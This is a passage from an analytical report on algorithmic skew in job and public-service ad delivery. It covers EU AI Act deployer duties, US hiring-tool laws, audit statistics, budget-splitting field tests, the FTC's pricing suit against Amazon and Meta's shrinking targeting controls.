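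The argument for treating the platform as the deployer is that it carries out the individual decisions about the mechanic ad itself, and the employer never sees them. The company with the screening tool, by contrast, can ignore an applicant's score. On this view, the employer buys a service from a company that uses its own AI system, much as it might pay a recruitment agency. The Act allows a provider to be its own deployer, because its definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use".

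Two examples in the Commission's 2026 draft give some support to the same reading, though neither was written to settle the point. In one, a recruitment agency "deploys" a tool that searches social media for candidates, and the draft doesn't describe the agency's clients as deployers. In the other, an online platform "uses" a matching tool to rank self-employed workers for its customers. The agency is an imperfect comparison because its recruiters can see and edit the shortlist. The draft's example about job ads on social media describes what advertisers supply and what the system does with it, but doesn't say which company is the deployer.

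Article 26 also requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people to inform those people that they are subject to the system. It is debatable whether choosing an audience for an ad counts as such a decision. If it does, an employer could add a notice to its ad, but the notice would not reach the women who were never shown the ad. The employer has no means of finding them, though the platform could notify all of its users.

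The table compares how the duties would work for the mechanic ad on each view.

| Duty | Employer as deployer | Platform as provider and deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions | Follows instructions that the platform wrote | Follows its own instructions |
| Assign overseers | Appoints someone who can pause the campaign | Appoints staff who can change or halt delivery |
| Input data | Answers for the ad and the chosen audience | Also answers for its data on users |
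| Monitor | Reads totals for its own campaign | Can examine auctions across all campaigns |
| Keep logs | Has few or none to keep | Keeps the auction records |
| Inform people | Reaches only those who saw the ad | Can reach all users |

The platform better fits the role of deployer for delivery, since only it could perform most of these duties in a way that affected the audience. The employer better fits the role for the choices it makes itself, such as the picture, the budget and the decision to continue after a worrying report. Nothing in the definition limits a system to one deployer, so both could hold the role, each for the part it controls. That seems the most sensible result, although the Act doesn't explain how two deployers would divide the work. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, an employer would be unwise to assume it has no duties.

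A platform might try to avoid both roles for high-risk use by declaring that its system is not meant for job ads. An employer that used it for a vacancy anyway could become the provider under Article 25, because it would have changed the system's intended purpose to a high-risk one. DLA Piper (2026) gives the same warning to organisations that use general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for high-risk tasks. The original provider would also have no duty to share documentation if it had clearly ruled out such a change. Meta would find it difficult to rule out job ads because it has rules specifically for them. Under the Act, a provider's sales material also helps determine a system's purpose, so a disclaimer in the small print would not help a platform that markets itself to recruiters.

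The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the general part of the May draft, are not binding. The Commission has yet to issue its separate guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers, so further guidance may come.

### When the duties start

None of the Article 26 duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). The amended Article 113 moves the start to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, including those that place job ads. The weaker duty on AI literacy already applies.

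Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Under the Act, a system built to these standards is presumed to comply with the matching requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines. By then they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on how providers manage quality, and were still developing the rest.

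The duties may not apply to some employers even after December 2027. Under Article 111, the Act covers high-risk systems on the market by that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) Ad platforms change their systems often, so the exception may not last long for them. But deployers generally don't know what the provider has changed, so an employer might not be able to tell whether Article 26 applies to it.

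### Three American approaches

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 26, but some states and cities put duties on employers that use automated hiring tools. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

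A New York employer's vendor may commission the audit, but the employer remains responsible for having a valid one. An employer can rely on an audit that combines data from several employers only if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The law protects people who have applied for a job and, under the city's guidance, does not cover outreach to potential candidates. An employer that screened its applicants with an audited tool could therefore comply even if an ad platform had shown the vacancy almost entirely to men.

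Compliance appears to be low. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found published audits for 18 of 391 employers and notices to candidates for 13. The study could not determine how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it and outsiders can't see which tools they use. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller pointed to weak enforcement. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

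Colorado's 2024 AI law came closer to the EU's approach. It required deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year and tell people when a system helps decide something important about them. Developers had to give deployers the documentation needed for these assessments, and some small deployers could use the developer's assessment instead of their own. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. Its original text is therefore a better guide to what legislators wanted from deployers than to what an employer in Colorado must do today.

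California applies its existing discrimination law to automated systems through employment regulations that took effect in October 2025. The regulations expressly cover systems that direct job ads to targeted groups, so they come closer to covering ad delivery than New York's law does. They don't require an employer to test a system for bias, but if someone brings a discrimination claim, the lack of testing counts as evidence, as do the quality, recency and results of any testing done. A vendor could supply such tests, though a general assurance that its product is fair would probably carry little weight.

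Employers in California must also keep data from their automated systems for four years. An employer that runs a job ad can store its own settings and the reports it receives, but it never has the data on users who were eligible to see the ad but didn't.

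## Can a deployer see what the system is doing?

An employer monitoring a job ad has to rely on the platform's report, but Meta provides its figures quickly. In their education audit, Imana and colleagues used a script to collect them at least once an hour through an interface Meta offers to advertisers. An employer could therefore notice within hours that its ad for mechanics was reaching mostly men, and pause it.

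The report leaves out race, bids and lost auctions, and it doesn't help with users whose gender the platform doesn't know. It also omits the make-up of the eligible audience, without which an employer can't tell how skewed its own audience is.

### Skewed compared with what?

Suppose a garage's ad has reached 2,000 people, 60% of them men, and that men make up 49% of local adults, 56% of the platform's local users and 58% of the users who were online while the ad ran. The audience is then 11, 4 or 2 percentage points more male than the baseline, depending on which group the garage uses as the baseline. With 2,000 people, chance alone would seldom move the result by more than about 2 points, so only the first two gaps count as skew.

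The garage can look up the first baseline in a census, but only the platform has the other two. The third is the fairest test of the delivery system because it accounts for who uses the platform and when. The first may matter more to a garage that wants more women to apply. The state agency that worked with Corpus and Koenecke had only the first kind of baseline.

### How auditors make their own baseline

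Outside auditors don't have the platform's baseline either, so they run paired ads and use the second as the baseline for the first. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, call paired ads the only known way to isolate the algorithm's role. If both ads reach an audience that is 60% Black, the researchers count no skew. If one audience is 60% Black and the other is 50%, and the difference is statistically significant, they attribute it to the platform's algorithm.

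Comparing paired ads reveals only differences in how the platform treats them. If the system steered both ads towards men equally, the auditor would see no gap and might wrongly conclude that delivery was unbiased.

To audit for race, auditors arrange for location to stand in for it, a technique that Ali and colleagues had already used in 2019. In the education audit it worked like this:

1. The researchers took North Carolina's public voter file, which records race.
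2. They picked 15,000 Black voters from one set of regions, including Raleigh, and 15,000 white voters from another, including Charlotte.
3. They uploaded the list to Meta as the audience for both ads.
4. They counted everyone the ads reached in the first set of regions as Black and everyone in the second as white. They ignored anyone who saw an ad elsewhere, such as people who were travelling.
5. They repeated the test with the races swapped between the regions, in case the places themselves made a difference.

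An employer would struggle to use this method. It works only if everyone in the audience from a given region is of the same race, which would hardly ever be true for a real job ad. So the employer would have to test an imitation of its campaign and assume that the real one behaved the same way. It would also need a voter file that records race, which only a few US states publish.

### When auditors have to guess

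Where no such file exists, auditors can infer race. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses a person's surname and location to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. The auditor then labels as Black anyone whose estimated probability of being Black is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%.

These labels can be very inaccurate. When Imana and colleagues applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters with a 50% threshold, 47% of the people it labelled Black were white, and 14% of those it labelled white were Black. Raising the threshold to 70% reduced the first figure to 38%. But a higher threshold excludes people whose names aren't strongly associated with one race, which makes it harder to build a large enough audience.

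Errors like these tend to hide skew. If nearly half of the "Black" group is white, an algorithm that treats Black and white users differently will appear to treat them more alike than it does. Imana and colleagues prove that, in their model, labelling errors always make real skew look smaller and never create the appearance of skew where none exists. They had expected errors could also exaggerate skew.

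The proof assumes that the labelling mistakes are unrelated to how the platform responds to people's true race. That may not hold in practice. For example, BISG may be more likely to identify Black people correctly if they live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, and a platform might treat them differently from Black people who live elsewhere. The measured gap could then be too large. Imana and colleagues cite a study of Uber users in which inferred race made some estimates of disparity too low and others too high, though inferred race could still help show the direction of a disparity.

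They also propose a correction, in which an auditor estimates the error rates on people whose race is known, works out how many mislabelled people each ad probably reached, and adjusts the counts. In simulations, the corrected test detected skew that the ordinary test missed. They have not yet tried it on real ads, and they acknowledge that it ignores uncertainty in the error rates. Adjusting the counts magnifies chance variation along with any real gap, so a corrected result that only just crosses the test's threshold for skew is weak evidence.

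### How many people does it take?

A simpler example shows how labelling errors affect the size of the sample an employer needs. Suppose the employer knows that its eligible audience is 50% men, and its ad is reaching an audience of 55% men. By convention, a test should have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The number of people the ad must reach is then

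n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the baseline (0.50), p₁ is the true share of men (0.55), and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the two chances. The answer is about 780. The formula assumes that each observation is independent, so an employer should count people rather than impressions. Three impressions shown to the same man say little more about the audience than one.

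Now suppose the labels are wrong for 20% of men and 20% of women. The share of the audience labelled male is then 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 45% = 53%. In the eligible audience the errors cancel and the share stays at 50%, so the visible gap falls from 5 points to 3. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so it rises to about 2,200.

The table extends the calculation to other error rates. Its last column is for an employer that doesn't know the baseline and has to measure it with a second ad. In this example, the second ad's audience is 50% men.

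| Labels that are wrong | Visible gap | People needed if the baseline is known | People needed for each of two paired ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 points | 780 | 1,600 |
| 10% | 4 points | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 20% | 3 points | 2,200 | 4,400 |
| 30% | 2 points | 4,900 | 9,800 |

The errors that Imana and colleagues measured for race are worse than any in the table. If one ad's audience was 43.5% Black and the paired ad's audience was 50% Black, the true gap of 6.5 points would appear as about 2.2 points, and an auditor would need nearly nine times as many people to detect it. In their simulations with about 650 impressions per ad, labelling errors could hide a gap of up to about 13 points.

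Even so, sample size is rarely the main obstacle, because ads reach people cheaply. Each $50 ad in the education audit reached at least 1,500 people. At that rate, an employer could reach 2,200 people for about $75 and 9,800 for less than $330. A small business filling one post might not spend that much, but a large recruiter would reach more people than that in its ordinary campaigns.

More data does not fix a poor baseline. If the garage's ad reached 200,000 people instead of 2,000, the garage would know more precisely that 60% of them were men, but it still wouldn't know whether to compare that with 49%, 56% or 58%. More data doesn't fix inaccurate labels either. They shrink the measured gap, and a larger sample makes that gap easier to detect but leaves the estimate of its size too small.

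Buying the ads is the smaller part of the test's cost. An employer also needs a comparison ad, demographic data, and someone who can design the test and interpret it. In the EU, it may also need people's consent to infer their race. It would then have to repeat the test whenever the platform changed its system, and it may not hear about those changes.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. An employer that tests 20 unskewed campaigns, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one. Imana and colleagues corrected for this in their education audit with Holm's method, which sets a stricter threshold when there are more tests, and their conclusions did not change. A recruiter watching a dashboard is unlikely to make this adjustment and may pause campaigns that have nothing wrong with them.

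### Why the platform's own experiments can mislead

Ad platforms offer A/B tests, which appear to avoid these problems. An advertiser supplies two versions of an ad, the platform randomly divides users between them, and the advertiser compares the results. Random assignment is the standard way to make a comparison fair because it makes the two groups alike on average.

The platform randomizes only who is eligible to see each version. Within each group, the delivery system then chooses whom to show the ad to, and it may choose different kinds of people for different versions. *Where A/B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2025) calls this "divergent delivery". The advertiser is then comparing two combinations of an ad and an audience, though it believes it is comparing only the ads.

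An invented example shows how far this can mislead. A garage tests two pictures for its mechanic ad, one of an engine and one of a team at work.

| | Engine | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Men's click rate | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Women's click rate | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Men's share of the audience | 80% | 30% |
| Overall click rate | 2.6% | 1.8% |

Men and women both click more often on the team picture. The engine picture still has the higher overall click rate because the platform showed it mainly to men, who click more on either version. A garage that looked only at the overall rate would drop the team picture, even though it appealed more to both sexes and reached far more women.

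In this example, the garage could discover the mistake by comparing the two pictures' click rates among men and among women separately. That would not be enough in general, because the delivery system may also sort people by interests, past purchases and other traits that don't appear in the report. The men who saw the engine picture may differ from the men who saw the team picture in ways the garage can't check.

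If the garage only wants clicks and expects the platform to keep delivering the ads in the same way, the overall result still shows that the engine picture is the better choice. But the garage can't learn from the test which picture people prefer, or why.

Auditors rely on the same differences in audience that spoil these tests, because they want to know who sees each ad. An employer could also use an A/B test to learn whether changing an ad's picture changes its audience, but it would still lack a baseline for judging whether either audience was skewed.

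### Can the deployer trust the vendor's description?

A deployer that can't observe a system has to rely on the vendor's account of how it works. The AI Act builds in this reliance by requiring deployers to monitor high-risk systems on the basis of the provider's instructions. But a vendor's account may be wrong. In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 22 states sued Amazon, alleging that it had told advertisers it used one pricing rule but applied another for more than seven years. Amazon denies deceiving anyone, and the case is pending.

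The dispute is about ads that appear next to search results in Amazon's store. Advertisers bid for a search term and pay when someone clicks. According to the complaint, Amazon told them that it ran a "second-price" auction, in which the winner pays about one cent more than the next-highest bid. Under that rule, an advertiser can safely bid the full amount a click is worth to it, because it will usually pay less. If winners pay their own bids, an advertiser does better to bid lower.

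The plaintiffs allege that Amazon calculated the second price and then raised it. PPC Land's *FTC and 22 states sue Amazon* describes the alleged method. After the auction picked a winner, Amazon estimated what the ad space was worth and charged that amount, called a "soft reserve", if it was higher than the second price, up to the limit of the winner's bid. Suppose an advertiser bids $5 and the next bid is $2. Under the rule Amazon allegedly described, the advertiser pays $2.01. With a soft reserve of $4 it pays $4, and with a soft reserve of $6 it pays $5.

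According to the complaint, advertisers buying Amazon's main type of search ad paid their full bid for 4% of clicks during part of autumn 2020 and for about 79% in 2024. The FTC alleges that the practice probably cost advertisers tens of billions of dollars. In an updated complaint, the plaintiffs also allege that Amazon raised prices by as much as 250%, according to Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%*.

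According to the complaint, as PPC Land describes it, many advertisers didn't notice the alleged conduct because their reports lacked the necessary figures. Amazon combined results for each search term and did not list the price of individual clicks or the runner-up's bid. Many advertisers also let Amazon adjust their bids automatically, so they didn't know what they had bid in a given auction. William Vickrey, the economist whose 1961 paper gave second-price auctions their name, had foreseen the problem and recommended showing the winner the second-best bid so that the winner could verify the price.

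In December 2021, according to the complaint, Amazon loosened a limit on its surcharges and prices jumped. Within days, more than 20 agencies and advertisers had complained, and some agencies suspected that they were paying close to their full bids. Amazon's staff prepared a reply that attributed the increase to shopping patterns around Black Friday and Cyber Monday. The advertisers had noticed the increase, and some had guessed its alleged cause, but they had no data to test Amazon's explanation.

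Amazon responds that since 2018 it has told advertisers, in its campaign setup tool, that a bid is the most they could pay. It says the materials the FTC cited are outdated or simplified and that few people saw them. It adds that reserve prices are common in the industry, and that the average cost of a click on its main search ads, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat from 2019 to 2024.

Amazon also estimates that advertisers saved over $8 billion between 2021 and 2025. PPC Land points out that this estimate compares Amazon's auction with one that ranks ads by bid alone, while the plaintiffs compare the price advertisers paid with the price the same auction had produced before the surcharge. Both calculations could be correct, but the plaintiffs' is more relevant to whether Amazon described its pricing accurately.

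Amazon argues that the description hardly matters, because advertisers adjust their bids in response to what they pay and how much they sell. It also argues that advertisers couldn't easily have used information about reserves, since nobody, including Amazon, can predict them. Even so, an advertiser that knew the general rule would have known not to bid $5 for a click expecting to pay $2.01. According to the complaint, the chief executive of one advertiser bid $5 on every search term after Amazon told him that the price depended on the next-lowest bid.

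The argument also assumes that advertisers can judge their results accurately, which can be difficult. Many use a marketing mix model, a statistical model that estimates how much each kind of advertising adds to sales. PPC Land reports that Niklas Heusch, a researcher at the online retailer Zalando, tested such a model on simulated data in which the true return on search ads was 4.2 times the amount spent. The model estimated 10.6 times, mainly because companies tend to advertise more when they already expect high sales, so it counted sales that would have happened anyway as results of the ads.

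Heusch got much closer, to about 4.1, with four simulated experiments that changed spending in some regions but not others. A large retailer could run experiments like these without knowing anything about Amazon's auction. It would learn whether its ads were worth the money, but not whether Amazon had followed its stated pricing rule.

The Amazon case is about prices, and the alleged surcharge was added after the auction had chosen a winner, so it did not necessarily change who saw an ad. In another case about what advertisers knew of an auction, a federal court ordered Google in September 2025 to disclose material changes to its ad auctions, according to PPC Land. The court had found that Google raised the price of text ads in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for the auction's normal fluctuations.

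## Can a deployer correct the outcome with the settings it has?

An employer whose job ad is reaching mostly men can try to change that without knowing the cause. It can change the picture, budget or goal, but it can't predict how far this will shift the audience. Budget splitting is more direct. The employer replaces one campaign with several, each aimed at one group with its own budget, so that the platform can't shift money between groups.

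### How to split a budget

For an ad that should reach men and women equally, the method works like this:

1. The advertiser runs an ordinary campaign and compares its audience with the target, here half men and half women.
2. It replaces the campaign with two copies, one open only to men and the other only to women.
3. It divides the old budget between them.
4. It checks what each copy pays per view and moves money towards the more expensive group until the audience matches the target.

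The last step matters because equal budgets rarely buy equal audiences. Suppose 1,000 impressions cost $20 for men and $25 for women. An advertiser that spends $500 on each group buys 25,000 impressions for men and 20,000 for women, so men get 55.6% of them. To even this out, it has to set each group's budget in proportion to the group's price:

group's budget = total budget × (target share × price) / (sum of target share × price over all groups)

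With a total budget of $1,000 and a target of half for each group, the formula gives $444 for men and $556 for women. Each amount buys about 22,200 impressions. The advertiser loses about 560 of its 45,000 impressions, or just over 1%.

The correction is this cheap only if prices stay the same. If the narrower campaign raised the price for women to $30, $556 would buy only about 18,500 impressions, and men would again get 54.5% of the total. The advertiser would then have to repeat the last step.

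Budget splitting works the same way whether a skew comes from predicted interest or from rival bids, because the money in the women's campaign can only buy ads shown to women. But the platform still chooses who sees the ad within each group, so it could show the women's campaign almost entirely to women under 30.

### A field test on Google Search

Corpus and Koenecke tried budget splitting with the state agency that wanted its ads for small-business help to reach men and women equally. The agency ran its original clicks and conversions campaigns for 31 weeks, then ran split-budget versions of both for six weeks in early 2025.

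Google labels each user male, female or unknown, and it doesn't let advertisers target unknown users alone. The agency could have excluded unknown users, but it wanted anyone in the state to be able to see the ads. Corpus and Koenecke also cite research suggesting that users labeled unknown are more likely to be poor or non-binary.

Google does allow a campaign to target unknown users together with one of the labelled groups, so the test used two pairs of campaigns. In the first pair, one campaign targeted women and the other targeted men and unknown users. In the second, one targeted men and the other targeted women and unknown users. The agency ran the pairs on alternating days and times to avoid bidding against itself, and started with half of the budget for each sex.

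The table shows men's share of spending and views among users whom Google labelled male or female. The ranges in brackets are 99% confidence intervals.

| Campaign and measure | Original | Split, men and women only | Split, unknown users included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks, spending | 56.3% (55.0–57.6) | 49.9% | 53.2% (49.5–56.8) |
| Clicks, views | 55.0% (54.8–55.4) | 52.2% (51.0–53.4) | 54.7% (53.3–56.1) |
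| Conversions, views | 48.6% (48.0–49.1) | 52.6% (50.8–54.3) | 49.4% (47.8–51.1) |

In the clicks campaign, targeting men and women separately split spending almost equally between them and removed a little over half of the skew in views. In a campaign as large as the original, more than 4,000 additional women would see the ad.

With the version that included unknown users, men's share of views moved much less, from 55.0% to 54.7%. The interval around 54.7% contains the starting value, so the test doesn't show that this version changed who saw the ad. Corpus and Koenecke recommend it as a middle ground between cost and skew, but the evidence that it reduces skew in views is weak.

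The conversions campaign had initially been shown slightly more to women. Separate targeting overcorrected, and men received 52.6% of views. Including unknown users brought men's share closest to half, but the interval for that result also contains the campaign's starting value.

Price differences probably explain why splitting the budget evenly didn't produce equal views. In the clicks campaign, men and women each received about half of the spending, but men received 52.2% of the views, which implies that a view by a woman cost about 10% more than a view by a man. If prices had stayed the same, spending about 52% of the budget on women would have equalized the views.

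The agency could not have worked this out from its earlier reports. In the original clicks campaign, men accounted for 56.3% of spending and 55.0% of views, so views by men cost about 5% more than views by women. An agency that set its budgets from those prices would have given men slightly more than half of the money and made the skew worse. Corpus and Koenecke therefore advise advertisers to keep revising the budgets, and warn that results are unstable at first, while the platform learns how to deliver the new campaigns.

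Splitting also raised costs. The price of 1,000 views was lowest in the original campaigns, which did not correct for skew, higher when the split included unknown users, and highest when it targeted men and women separately. Imana and colleagues still found that budget splitting reached more people for the same money than Meta's own correction system.

These results come from one agency, which ran the split campaigns in a different season from the originals and had no unsplit campaign running alongside them, so some of the change could be due to the time of year. The agency also used Google's labels both to target the campaigns and to measure the result, so it couldn't tell from its figures which users Google had mislabelled.

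The agency had difficulty even getting the figures, because the marketing firm it had hired to run its ads owned the data, kept no documentation and supplied figures only in response to individual requests. The agency has since listed the data it will require from future contractors.

### When the label is wrong

A split can work only if the campaign for a group reaches that group. Gelauff, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Advertising for Demographically Fair Outcomes*, tested this in Durham, North Carolina, where residents could vote on which local projects the city should fund. The city wanted voters to resemble its adult population by race and age. The researchers ran Facebook ads inviting people to vote, then asked those who did to fill in a short survey, which provided demographic information independent of Facebook's labels.

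They began with the categories that Facebook offered at the time. One campaign targeted people Facebook had classed as interested in African American culture or as having an African American "multicultural affinity". African Americans made up 37% of the city's population but only 21% of the people who voted through this campaign. A campaign open to everyone brought in more African American votes per dollar, although African Americans were a smaller share of its voters.

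No division of the budget could have solved this problem. If the best available campaign draws 21% of its voters from a group, combining it with worse campaigns can't raise that share.

The researchers then uploaded a list of African American voters from the state's public register. In this campaign, 69% of the people who voted were African American. In a similar campaign in Greensboro, another city in the state, the figure was 70%.

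A voter list leaves out everyone who isn't registered. To reach those people, Gelauff and colleagues tried Facebook's "lookalike" audiences, which consist of users Facebook considers similar to the people on a list. In Durham, the lookalike campaign for African Americans again reached only 21%. In Greensboro, men received 55.5% of the views in a campaign built from a list of women and 52.8% in one built from a list of men.

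Facebook's tools have changed since then, so these figures may not describe what an advertiser would get today. But the researchers had to survey voters to find out that the settings didn't work. An advertiser that relied on the name of a setting could have paid extra without correcting the outcome.

### Which groups should the advertiser check?

Balancing an audience by one characteristic can leave it unbalanced by another. Gelauff and colleagues split their Greensboro campaigns by race and by age but not by sex. Women made up 55% of the list of voters who weren't African American but cast 86% of the votes that came through that campaign. They made up 61% of the African American list and cast 74% of its votes.

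Facebook's delivery may not have caused the imbalance, because the figures count votes and so also reflect who chose to take part after seeing the ad. Whatever the cause, an organiser that monitored only race and age would have missed it.

An advertiser could try to guard against this by splitting its campaign by every characteristic at once. But two racial groups, three age groups and two sexes already make 12 combinations, and small campaigns cost more to run. When Gelauff and colleagues replaced one campaign costing $100 a day with four random quarters at $25 each, the average cost of a click rose and varied more. When they ran the full campaign again, its costs were similar to before, so the increase was not caused by people tiring of the ad.

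Fewer, larger campaigns may be enough. In a simulation based on the Greensboro data, four campaigns brought 11 of the 12 groups to their full share of the vote, at about $34 per vote. Bringing all 12 to at least half their share cost about $22 per vote. The simulation assumes that the advertiser already knows how each group will respond, but an advertiser would normally have to spend money to learn this.

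Most advertisers will therefore have to choose a few groups to check. Corpus and Koenecke suggest starting with groups historically excluded from whatever the ad offers. That is sensible advice for a garage hiring mechanics, because the likely imbalance is obvious, but it is less helpful when nobody expects the skew. An advertiser also cannot check groups for which it has no data, such as racial groups on Meta's platforms.

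### How much balance is worth paying for

The advertiser also has to decide what a fair audience would be, which the platform can't do for it. GetCalFresh, a service run by the non-profit Code for America, helps Californians apply for food benefits. In San Diego County, Spanish is the main language of 23% of adults living in poverty, but Spanish speakers made up only about 7% of the applicants who came through GetCalFresh's Google ads.

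To find out why, Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023) ran separate English and Spanish campaigns for GetCalFresh and reported the results in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*. The Spanish ads cost 3.8 times as much per completed application as the English ads when Google's software bid for as many applications as possible, and 1.4 times as much when it aimed for a set price per application. The researchers suspect that fewer people search for food benefits in Spanish, but they couldn't rule out causes inside Google's system, such as lower quality scores for Spanish ads.

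In one of their estimates, spending GetCalFresh's entire budget of about $400 a day on English ads would bring in 36 English speakers and 3 Spanish speakers. Spending it all on Spanish ads would bring in 7 English speakers and 13 Spanish speakers. On those figures, GetCalFresh could raise the Spanish-speaking share to 23% by spending about 42% of the money on Spanish ads. It would then get about 31 applications a day instead of the 39 it would get with only English ads, with 4 more from Spanish speakers and 12 fewer from English speakers.

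That is a much larger sacrifice than the 1% in the earlier example, and reasonable people could disagree about whether to accept it. Koenecke and colleagues asked 1,532 Democrats and Republicans to choose between divisions of the budget. About 27% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans preferred the division that produced the most applications. The rest were willing to give up some applications to reach more Spanish speakers.

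The answers depended on how the researchers framed the question. When asked to choose between helping one Spanish speaker and helping several English speakers, most members of both parties chose the larger number. Koenecke and colleagues argue that the choice between budgets is closer to the decision an advertiser faces, which seems right. They did not survey benefit applicants specifically or offer the survey in Spanish.

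GetCalFresh changed its budget after the study and now aims for roughly the 23% share. It could do this because search terms and language settings let it separate the two groups without needing Google to guess anyone's ethnicity.

### Why an employer can't use this method

The tests on Google and Facebook all involved ads for public services: help for small businesses, local votes and food benefits. Skewed delivery of such ads can do harm, but US anti-discrimination law focuses much more on jobs, housing and credit. Platforms bar US advertisers from demographic targeting in those areas, so an employer that finds a skew in who sees its job ad can't correct it by running separate campaigns for men and women. Meta's rule against targeting job ads by gender seems to create the same obstacle outside the US.

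Budget splitting requires a campaign that only women can see. A second campaign for men with a suitable budget would make the pair fair, but the platform's ban applies to each campaign separately. There is a good reason for the ban, because if platforms allowed such pairs, a dishonest employer could start both campaigns and then pause the one for women.

The ban therefore blocks honest correction along with deliberate exclusion. A platform could allow balance without allowing exclusion by letting advertisers set a minimum share for every group within a single campaign, but only the platform could build that setting.

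The remaining settings are weaker. A larger budget may bring in more women, as it did for Ali and colleagues, and a higher bid cap may too. But some advertisers can't raise their cap. Google's grants of free advertising to non-profits limit bids to $2 per click, which may shut out women where clicks from women cost more.

An employer can also look for applicants elsewhere. Corpus and Koenecke advise public bodies to consider offline outreach, and describe a campaign for a health insurance programme in Georgia. The campaign spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on Google and Meta ads and still missed its enrolment target. Outside evaluators suggested working with libraries, religious organisations and the communities where few people had enrolled. A garage could contact local colleges that train mechanics, but this would not correct the skew in its ad.

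### Settings that are disappearing

Meta has also been removing some of advertisers' settings. In January 2025, it stopped letting them exclude people from an audience using detailed targeting, which covers traits such as interests. Its notice, *Removal of Detailed Targeting Exclusions* by Alston and Hakobyan (2025), reports that the median cost per conversion in a test was 22.6% lower without these exclusions. Meta later merged some of the remaining options, and campaigns that still used the old ones were due to stop running from 15 January 2026, according to The Keyword's *Meta to remove detailed targeting options in Ads Manager*.

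Meta next reduced advertisers' control over placements, the places in its apps where an ad can appear, such as Facebook's search results. In October 2025, it introduced a default that let some campaigns spend up to 5% of their budget on each placement the advertiser had excluded, unless the advertiser opted out. Hutchinson (2026) reported on 20 August, in *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements*, that Meta was warning some advertisers that it would remove these exclusions altogether, along with the option to keep an ad off a whole platform.

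PPC Land's *Some Meta advertisers lose placement controls with bid cuts capped at 90* (2026) reported in late August that the placement control had disappeared from some accounts, although Meta's help pages still described it as available. By 12 October, Meta had removed it from campaigns that seek engagement, leads, app promotion or sales, according to *Meta offers updated ad placement control guidance* (Hutchinson, 2026). Campaigns that seek awareness or traffic still had it, but Hutchinson expected them to lose it too. Advertisers can still block some content and publishers across their whole account.

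An employer that wants people to click through to its vacancy page can choose the traffic goal and, for now, keep control of placements, but an employer that collects applicants' details through a leads campaign can't control where its ad appears. Losing that control could affect who sees a job ad, since women made up a far smaller share of the views of Lambrecht and Tucker's STEM ad on Instagram than on Facebook. An advertiser that noticed such a gap could once have taken its ad off Instagram.

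Meta has a commercial argument for these changes, and many advertisers would probably welcome cheaper results. Besides the 22.6% figure, Meta says automatic placement lowered the cost per action by an average of 11.7% in an experiment. PPC Land points out that Meta hasn't published the experiment's sample size, its dates or how the comparison group chose its placements.

But a lower average cost doesn't show who saw the ads. If an automatic system saves money by showing an ad to fewer women because they cost more to reach, the saving appears in these figures as an improvement, even if the advertiser wanted a balanced audience.

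Some vendors have added settings. In 2025, Microsoft and Amazon both gave advertisers more ways to exclude websites or types of content. In October 2026, Meta began letting advertisers state which ages and gender each picture or video suits best, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta offers creative targeting for ads*. This could help an advertiser show different pictures to men and women, but it doesn't reserve any of the budget for either group. Meta's terms in force from 30 October also make advertisers solely responsible for its AI edits to their ads, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*.

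Meta's "value rules" are a more promising addition. They let an advertiser raise its bids by up to 1,000% or cut them by up to 90% for people of a certain age, gender or location, or for a certain placement. PPC Land notes that a 90% cut can't replace an exclusion, because the ad will still win some auctions. Raising bids is more useful for correcting skew. In the earlier example, the bid for the mechanic ad was $10, but reaching women took more than $12. A rule that added 25% for women would have raised the bid to $12.50 and won those auctions.

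An advertiser would have to find the right percentage by trial and error, since it doesn't know the bid that the percentage applies to. An employer also may not be able to use such a rule for a vacancy, because bidding more for women is very close to targeting by gender, which Meta prohibits in job ads.

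## What can a human overseer add?

An employer that can't rebalance its audience can still assign someone to monitor the campaign, and the AI Act would require this if the employer counts as a deployer. That person can't fix a skewed job ad by checking the system's decisions one at a time and correcting the bad ones, as people tend to imagine an overseer doing, because the skew lies in the pattern of decisions and each decision may look fine on its own.

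### Skew does not show in a single decision

Suppose a recruiter could watch the mechanic ad's auctions one at a time and reverse any of them. The ad wins the auction for a man who follows car-repair pages and loses the one for a woman who has been reading about gardens. Neither result looks wrong, and both would also occur in a campaign with balanced delivery. The recruiter could therefore approve every result and still end up with an audience that is 96% men.

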